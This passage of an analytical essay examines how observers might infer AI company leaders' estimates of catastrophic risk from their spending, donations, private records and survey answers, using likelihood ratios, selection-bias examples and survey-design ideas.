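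Musk has given much the same advice for the opposite reason. Fortune (2026) reports that in January he told podcast listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because AI and robots would bring a world without scarcity. A decision to stop saving therefore doesn't by itself show whether someone shares Soares's fear or Musk's optimism. Musk's own finances don't show whether he believes his advice. Rogelberg (2026) notes that he spent the weeks before SpaceX's share sale, which made him the world's first trillionaire, saying that money would one day not matter.

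People who expect powerful AI may also have a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before AI takes over human work, because their wealth at that point will determine their share of what AI produces. This gives even a leader who is frightened of AI another reason to keep all their stock.

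If a company leader skipped retirement contributions, as Soares does, it would reveal almost nothing about their beliefs. American employees can put roughly $25,000 a year into a workplace retirement account, which is about a millionth of a $20 billion fortune. To make a comparable sacrifice, a leader would have to sell a large part of their shares and spend the money soon. That would be hard to do on personal pleasures alone, since spending $10 billion in five years takes about $5.5 million a day. Borrowing against the shares would be easier but less informative, because rich founders often do that to get cash without paying tax on a sale.

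Time is scarcer than money for a wealthy AI leader. A leader in their forties who expected to die within ten years might leave work to travel or be with their children. One who expected the abundance Musk predicts would have less reason to hurry, since they could do those things later. Suppose 5% of leaders who thought catastrophe almost certain would retire, for any reason, compared with 2% of other leaders. Retiring would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and would raise the probability that a leader was this pessimistic from, say, 10% to 22%. Staying at work would barely lower that probability, because a pessimistic leader who still hoped to prevent the catastrophe would have good reason to keep working.

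## Combining actions with words and private records

Most of what the public knows about AI leaders' conduct has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3, so hardly any single action shows that a leader fears a catastrophe. Several such actions together could make a strong case, but not if they all come from the same motive.

### Three actions, one motive

Suppose a leader gives money to AI safety research, supports a safety law and publishes a long report on the dangers of the company's models. If each of these things is something 40% of worried leaders and 20% of unworried ones would do, each one has a likelihood ratio of 2. An observer who multiplies the ratios gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises a 50% estimate that the leader is worried to 89%.

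That multiplication is correct only if the actions are independent given the belief. Among worried leaders, those who give the money must be as likely as the rest to support the law or publish the report, and the same must hold among unworried leaders. The three actions may still be correlated among leaders as a whole, because worry would make each more likely.

The actions are not independent if leaders do all three to gain a reputation for being responsible. The observer then has to estimate how likely a worried leader who has taken the earlier actions is to take the next one, and divide that by the probability for an unworried leader who has also taken them. For example, 90% of the worried donors and 85% of the unworried donors might also support the law. Of the leaders who had done both, 95% of the worried and 92% of the unworried might publish the report.

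| Action | Ratio if independent | Estimate so far | Ratio if reputation drives all three | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives money | 2 | 67% | 2 | 67% |
| Supports the law | 2 | 80% | 90 ÷ 85 = 1.06 | 68% |
| Publishes the report | 2 | 89% | 95 ÷ 92 = 1.03 | 69% |

The combined ratio falls from 8 to about 2.2. The law and the report add almost nothing to it, because a leader who wanted the reputation enough to give something up for it would probably have done both anyway.

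This mistake is easy to make with Dario Amodei. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, the founders' pledge and his essay calling for a slowdown all help Anthropic recruit and keep people who care about safety. If their ratios are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, multiplying them gives 4.5, which would raise a 50% estimate that he is worried to 82%. But if the recruiting and retention motive explains most of the pledge and the essay, the combined ratio is much closer to 2.

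Several actions together are stronger evidence of a belief when no single rival motive explains them all. Elon Musk paid for safety research in 2015, before he had an AI laboratory, and supported California's safety bill in 2024, when he had one. A wish to slow OpenAI down could explain his support for the bill but not the grant. These two actions are probably closer to independent than Amodei's three, although Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and may also want to look consistent.

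Public statements and public actions usually share a motive, because the same people see both. Someone who makes a generous pledge to look responsible will also say responsible things, so the statements add little evidence of what they believe. A record that the writer expected nobody else to read, such as Greg Brockman's journal, wasn't written to impress an audience. It can also show why someone acted. If a leader sold shares and wrote in a diary that week that there might not be long left to spend the money, the sale would become good evidence of fear. Private records can also support motives other than fear. Brockman's 2018 email calling the moral high ground "our biggest tool" makes it more plausible that concern for reputation was behind some of what OpenAI's founders said about safety.

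### What becomes public

Leaders announce gifts that make them look good, and journalists look for bunkers because readers enjoy the stories. Lawsuits disclose the private records of people involved in disputes. Musk's case exposed years of private messages among OpenAI's founders, but the public has little comparable material from Google DeepMind or Meta. Lawsuits may also make people less frank in future records. Sam Altman, for example, stopped writing letters to his son.

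A newspaper may report that an AI leader has a bunker, but it will hardly run a story about a leader who doesn't. Leaving out such absences can completely change the result. Imagine ten opportunities to do something that 40% of worried leaders and 20% of unworried ones would do. A leader takes three of them, and the press reports those three. Even if the choices are independent, the calculation should include all ten:

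- The three actions have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
- Each missed opportunity has a ratio of 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, and seven of these multiply to about 0.13.
- The ratio for all ten choices is therefore about 1.07.

An observer who knows about only the three actions would raise a 50% estimate to 89%, but one who knows about all ten choices would raise it to just 52%.

Observers can create the same problem themselves by deciding afterwards which actions count. Someone who wants to show that Altman is worried can mention his gas masks and leave out his son, or do the reverse to show that he isn't. Observers can also choose the interpretation afterwards, since either selling shares or keeping them could be read as a sign of fear.

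In a fairer test, researchers would publish their plan before collecting any information. The plan would list the leaders, the actions to look for, the period covered and whether each action would count as evidence for or against fear. The researchers would also choose a comparison group of executives outside AI with similar wealth, perhaps the heads of drug, energy and software companies, and search just as hard for information about them.

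Suppose researchers found that 6 of 12 AI leaders (50%) and 24 of 60 other executives (40%) had shelters. The 40% would be a useful estimate of how often rich executives build shelters without any special reason to fear AI, though a few of them might fear it too. The ten-point gap would be very weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because one shelter fewer would lower the AI leaders' figure to 42%.

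### Why choices are not enough

Even a complete and fairly chosen list of a leader's actions would not reveal their p(doom), because of the identification problem. The economist Charles Manski (2004) illustrates this problem in *Measuring Expectations* with the ultimatum game, a common economics experiment. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people value fairness.

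Manski imagines six kinds of proposer. Three want as much money as possible for themselves, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers have different expectations about which offers the other player will accept. If they had $100 to divide, they would make these offers:

| Proposer's expectation | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
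| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Chance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Chance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $50, and two of those four are selfish. Nobody can tell from the offer alone whether a proposer is being fair or fears a refusal.

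Economists usually get around this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds that implausible, because a student guessing what a degree will pay has the same trouble with limited data as an economist studying the question. The assumption doesn't help with AI leaders, because nobody knows the correct probability of a catastrophe. Manski concludes that researchers should ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked people how likely they are to lose their jobs, become victims of crime or die.

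He also suggests letting people answer with a range. A leader who says "between 2% and 40%" may describe their uncertainty more accurately than one who says 25%.

### How to ask AI leaders

Several leaders have given a p(doom) in interviews, but they were answering vague questions under their own names. An anonymous survey might produce different numbers. In 2021 a researcher sent questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues and received 44 replies, according to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. The anonymous estimates were higher than published ones. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggests that people are more willing to put their names to low numbers, but also suspects chance and the influence of knowing who sent the survey.

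A dozen famous people are hard to keep anonymous in a survey. If eleven put the risk of catastrophe below 30% and one put it at 90%, reporters would soon be guessing who gave the high answer. For sensitive questions, survey researchers can ask each person to toss a coin secretly, say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about the person who gave it, but the method is imprecise for small groups. Suppose 20 leaders were asked this way whether they put the risk at 10% or more, and 14 said yes. The researchers would attribute about ten of those answers to heads and estimate that four of the other ten leaders, or 40%, put the risk that high. Chance alone could easily make that estimate 20 points too high or too low. Leaders could also still lie to influence lawmakers who read the results.

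The survey would have to define the event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some insiders use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Even with a fairly careful definition, two people who expect much the same future could give very different numbers. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it, even if no humans of the present-day kind remained.

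These were leaders of the AI safety field, not of AI companies, and some readers objected that the organizers had invited people who already thought alike. The choice of respondents can greatly change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, while the audience's was between 40% and 60% before the event. People who go to an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most. A survey of company heads could be skewed in the same way if the least worried didn't reply.

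Open questions about researchers' worries don't measure how likely they think extinction is. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% mentioned an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But a researcher who worries most about misuse may still put the probability of extinction at 5%. Questions about policy don't reveal a probability either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, which someone could want whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

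*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better model for question wording. Its 272 experts estimated the chance of harm on a stated scale, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, over the next five years. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing such harm if current trends continued. With practical precautions, five kinds stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. None of these figures is a p(doom), because a $100 billion loss is far milder than extinction. But researchers could ask company heads about extinction in the same way.

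Asking what leaders expect or would do under other conditions could also separate people who now act alike. Ames, Brook and Cole, the three imaginary founders, all build AI, but they would answer these questions differently:

| Question | Ames | Brook | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe if your company carries on? | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| How likely is it if your company closes? | 1% | 30% | 25% |
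| Would you stop if every rival stopped too? | No | Yes | No |

Brook's answers fit the race argument, while Cole, who wouldn't mind machines replacing humanity, would carry on regardless.

The psychologist Elke Weber points out in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* that any scenario a researcher describes is inevitably incomplete. A founder would want to know whether "every rival" included Chinese companies, who would check that they had stopped, and how long they would stop for. Two founders with the same beliefs might give different answers, yes if they imagined a strict treaty and no if they imagined a loose promise. The answers also would not commit the founders to anything until the condition came true. But if researchers recorded them beforehand, observers could compare them with what the founders later did.

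Nobody seems to have published a survey like this of the heads of the leading AI companies. The closest is probably the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), which collects public statements about extreme risks by each company's leaders. For Google, it includes chief executive Sundar Pichai's remark that the biggest risk could be missing out, and a statement about AI risk signed by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The two men were addressing different questions, so their statements can't show how far apart their estimates of the risk are.

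### How audiences judge a messenger

Audiences also judge speakers by their conduct, but trusting a speaker is different from knowing what the speaker believes. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied this trust in climate researchers. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes their first two online surveys, which involved about 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a leading climate researcher who gives a talk advising people to fly less and save energy at home. The experimenters randomly varied what they told participants about the speaker's own habits.

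Participants then rated the speaker's credibility using six statements, which the experimenters combined into a score from −1 to +1. A speaker who used little energy at home averaged +0.55, while one with a large house and a high energy bill averaged 0.00. Flying reduced credibility less than high home energy use did. Buying carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, restored only part of the lost credibility.

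In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated the home-energy test with 3,646 people and found scores of +0.51 and +0.07. The wasteful speaker also won about 0.2 points less support, on a five-point scale, for most of the policies he recommended. In another experiment, speakers who had reformed their habits were about as credible as those with a low footprint. The speakers were fictional, and the participants in the repeat were more liberal than Americans in general. But Sparkman (2020) notes a similar effect in real campaigns, where advocates of solar power persuade fewer residents to install panels if they have none themselves.

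Only one of the six statements asked whether the speaker was sincere. Others asked whether his behaviour matched his advice, whether he had good reasons for it and whether participants trusted his authority. In the repeat, the wasteful and thrifty speakers had the same scientific record, with more than 150 publications, so a big house was no reason to think its owner knew less about the climate. It was also poor evidence that he doubted the danger, because one house has almost no effect on global warming. A frightened researcher might keep it for comfort, just as a frightened AI leader might keep working if stopping alone would change nothing. An audience may misjudge what both of them believe even if it is right to call them hypocrites.

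These experiments are also a reason to discount leaders' public sacrifices. If modest living makes a speaker more persuasive, anyone who wants to persuade people has a reason to live modestly, whatever they believe.

### A large audience is not evidence

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, his first post reached many times more people than Jan Leike's similar warning had in 2024. Lichtenberg gives two possible reasons. Americans had turned against new data centres early in 2026, so many were ready to hear bad news about AI. The post may also have spread through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's claim.

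In an information cascade, people copy others because doing so seems sensible. For example, suppose people in a line decide in turn whether to endorse a warning. Each has a private clue, and a clue in favour is twice as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. The first two people have clues in favour and endorse the warning. The third has a clue against, but endorses it too because the first two clues outweigh it. Everyone after them reasons the same way. A thousand endorsements then contain the evidence of only two clues, a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 50% estimate to 80%. If ten people had each relied only on their own clue, and all ten clues were in favour, their endorsements would have given a ratio of more than 1,000.

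In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg says the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Many of the signers know the technology at first hand, but they also work together and read the same arguments, and some probably signed because colleagues had. Their signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,100 independent judgments would be. Researchers could learn more by asking each signer privately for a probability before showing them anyone else's.
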